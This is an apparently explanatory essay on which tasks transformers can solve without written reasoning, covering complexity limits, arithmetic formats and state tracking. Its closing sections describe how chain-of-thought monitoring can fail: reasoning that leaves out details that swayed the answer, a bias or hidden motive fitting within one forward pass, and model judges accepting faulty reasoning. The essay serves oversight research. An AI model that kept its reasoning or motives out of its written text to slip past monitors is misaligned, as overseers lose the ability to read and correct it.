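| 3 | Change it using its own value | x = x + 5 |
| 4 | Copy or swap variables | x = y |

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, ordinary transformers can't solve tasks above level 3 at every input length. Transformers trained directly on these tasks fell far short of that limit. They failed on longer inputs even at level 1, and at level 4 they couldn't learn the task even at the lengths they trained on. Models with recurrent layers handled much longer inputs at the first three levels and had limited success at level 4.

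Commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well at levels 1 and 2. At levels 3 and 4, their accuracy fell as the sequences grew and came close to zero on the hardest problems.

Written reasoning removes the theoretical limit if the number of steps can grow with the input. A transformer can track the cups with a number of steps proportional to the input length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems if the number of steps grows even slightly faster.

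### The conjecture after the results of autumn 2026

The limit on tracking the cups depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which nobody has proved. It's worth checking that this conjecture hasn't been disproved, because several others in complexity theory were disproved in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists the Exponential Time Hypothesis, its strong version and the 3SUM conjecture as disproved.

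Those three conjectures were about how much total time certain problems take. Their refutation doesn't settle whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is about how far a calculation can run in parallel.

The other major results don't settle the question of TC⁰ and NC¹ either. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's work in theoretical computer science up to 7 October, including a proof that randomness doesn't help computers with very little memory, but no result on TC⁰ and NC¹. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) covers the proofs of late November, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

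The conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ appears to remain open, since two papers from November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, still assume it. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* described proving strong limits on TC⁰ as a central open problem.

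The question of whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could be settled soon. Aaronson was especially surprised that AI could prove that problems have a minimum difficulty, which is the kind of proof needed to show that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Such a proof would turn the limit on tracking the cups into a theorem. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the theoretical argument for the limit would fail, but the trained transformers' poor results would remain.

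### Four questions to ask about a task

Together, the experiments and the theory suggest four questions:

1. How many parts of the input does the hardest output token depend on?
2. How many steps must follow one another?
3. Do the tokens and positions line up, so that the model can find the parts that belong together?
4. Did training reward the intermediate results, either directly or through easier examples?

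The first thing to check is how difficult the hardest token is to compute, because an average over tokens can hide it. The hardest token is the first one in a sum written with the highest digit first, and one in the middle in a product. The second thing to check is whether a rough estimate is enough, as it usually is for the first digit of a product.

The second question is easy to get wrong, because a task that people do step by step may not need to be done that way. Take the running total that Sato and colleagues used, where any total below zero becomes zero. With the inputs 4, −6 and 5, the final total is 5. You can find it by going through the inputs in order, or by taking the largest of 0, the last input (5), the sum of the last two inputs (−1) and the sum of all three (3). A model could compute those sums at the same time. So the fact that the models got only 5.6% of answers right when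 they had to write the final total first doesn't show that the task needs a long chain of steps.

The second question can rule out silent answers for a whole architecture. Every ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if the chain of necessary steps grows with the input, it will need written steps once the input is long enough. The answers to the other three questions usually affect whether a particular model succeeds, and they can change with the tokenizer, format or training data.

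### Applying the questions

The answers below assume that the model writes the highest digit first.

| Task | Inputs behind the hardest token | Steps that must follow one another | Do tokens and positions line up? | Did training reward the intermediate results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers up to 999 | Up to 6 digits | Few | Usually | Probably, since short sums are common |
| Two 20-digit numbers | Up to 40 digits | Few, if carries run in parallel | Often not | Rarely for long carries |
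| Four numbers up to 999 | Up to 12 digits | Few | Usually | Weakly, since the units are hard to learn |
| Two four-digit numbers multiplied | 8 digits | Products, column totals, then carries | Usually, at a fixed length | Only with suitable examples or targets |
| A question that joins two facts | Two facts | Two look-ups | No columns to match | Depends on how the model learned the facts |
| Five cups after 1,000 swaps | All 1,000 swaps | About ten rounds in pairs, or 1,000 one by one | Depends on how the text lists the swaps | Rarely |

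These answers lead to the following verdicts:

| Task | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers up to 999 | No written steps needed | Measured: Llama 3 8B got about 99% right |
| Two 20-digit numbers | No written steps needed with a suitable format and encoding | Measured in small models, with numbers of up to 200 digits |
| The same sums in a typical deployed model | Unreliable when carries are long | Inferred from shorter sums |
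| Four numbers up to 999 | No written steps needed after enough training | Measured in small models |
| The same sums in a current large model | Probably reliable | Inferred from its results on harder arithmetic |
| Two four-digit numbers multiplied | No written steps needed, though some models fail without them | Measured: 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, 33.2% for GPT-5.2 |
| A question that joins two facts | Depends on the model and the facts | Measured: 17% for Claude Opus 4, 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, and longer chains for GPT-6 Astra |
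| Five cups after many swaps | Written steps needed once the sequence is too long for the layers | Inferred from theory, and assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

Only the last task has a firm reason to need written steps. That conclusion is inferred, and it applies only to ordinary transformers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a version of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, that can in principle track the cups over a sequence of any length without writing anything. Redwood Research reports that the open model Kimi-K3 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, but doesn't say whether it uses this version.

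### Does format still matter in larger models?

There is good evidence that format matters less as models improve. Commas helped GPT-4o much less than they helped GPT-3.5, and reversing the digits of short sums made almost no difference to a pretrained Qwen-Math model. GPT-5.5 got nearly all four-digit products right without filler. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so the large format effects in small transformers may not carry over to pretrained models.

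There is also evidence that number format still matters. GPT-4o gained more from commas when the numbers were longer. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash multiplied far more accurately than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Earlier Qwen and Gemini models used single-digit tokens, while Claude and OpenAI's open models group digits in threes. If the newer models kept those schemes, the scores match Kreitner and colleagues' finding that small models multiplied much better with single-digit tokens.

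But GPT-5.5 doesn't fit that pattern if it also groups digits in threes. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that tokenization caused the gap.

Format effects are also likely to last because forward passes are not getting much deeper. Redwood Research found no significant growth in the depth of open models in recent years. Better training can make fuller use of the same layers, but a format that wastes some of them still leaves fewer for the calculation.

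Format will most likely stop mattering for any task of a fixed size but will still matter for the longest problems a model can solve. This is an inference, because the direct comparisons of digit grouping used models from 2024 or earlier.

### What a failed test says about visibility

If a task is too hard for a model to do silently, the model has to write out its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Someone who wants to rely on this needs more evidence than one failed test. Qwen3.5-397B failed completely at four-digit multiplication until the prompt included worked examples, and Bai and colleagues' two-layer design failed until they changed the training.

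Measuring opaque serial depth would not have predicted either change. Redwood Research states that training a model to do several previously written steps in one pass leaves its depth the same. Depth limits how long a chain of unwritten steps can be, but a model can learn to do much more within that limit.

It makes sense to test a task in several formats, with worked examples and with the problem repeated, before concluding that the model needs written reasoning to do it. The best score is a lower bound on what the model can do silently, and each new version of the model needs to be tested again.

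### Text that helps the model but explains nothing

Even if a calculation has to pass through text, the text may not explain it. The one-layer models with position coupling wrote sums of up to 200 digits, lowest digit first. Each digit helped the model work out the next carry, so the answer served as working memory across up to 200 passes, although a reader sees only the sum.

Opaque serial depth counts every one of those digits as a readable point, so it measures this long calculation as a series of short ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point shows part of a calculation's state at one moment, not the method behind it. This limitation does no harm with addition because anyone can check the answer, but it matters more if the reader wants to know why a model made a decision.

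Written reasoning in ordinary language can also omit important influences on a model's answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues showed this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), using difficult tasks such as medical diagnosis. They chose cases in which the model almost never gave the right answer without reasoning first. Then they removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached that answer. Some details clearly influenced the answer, but the model's reasoning almost never mentioned their influence.

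Written reasoning can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. A model might need text to work through a set of laboratory results, then take the patient's sex into account within a single pass. An influence can also slightly shift many passes without needing a written step of its own. Bürger and colleagues found signs of this for two details in the diagnosis task. They suggest that an influence reliably shows up in the text only if the model has to spend many passes in a row on it.

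The tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to dangerous behaviour in larger models. Still, they suggest asking the four questions about the thing a monitor is meant to catch, as well as about the task as a whole. A bias or hidden motive may fit into one pass even when the long calculation it affects needs written steps.

A monitor can also miss a visible mistake. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury could read the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53%.

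In one case, the analysis blamed a flaw on characters that mark the end of a piece of text. This was wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same character. All three judges accepted the explanation, even though the faulty reasoning was written in the analysis.
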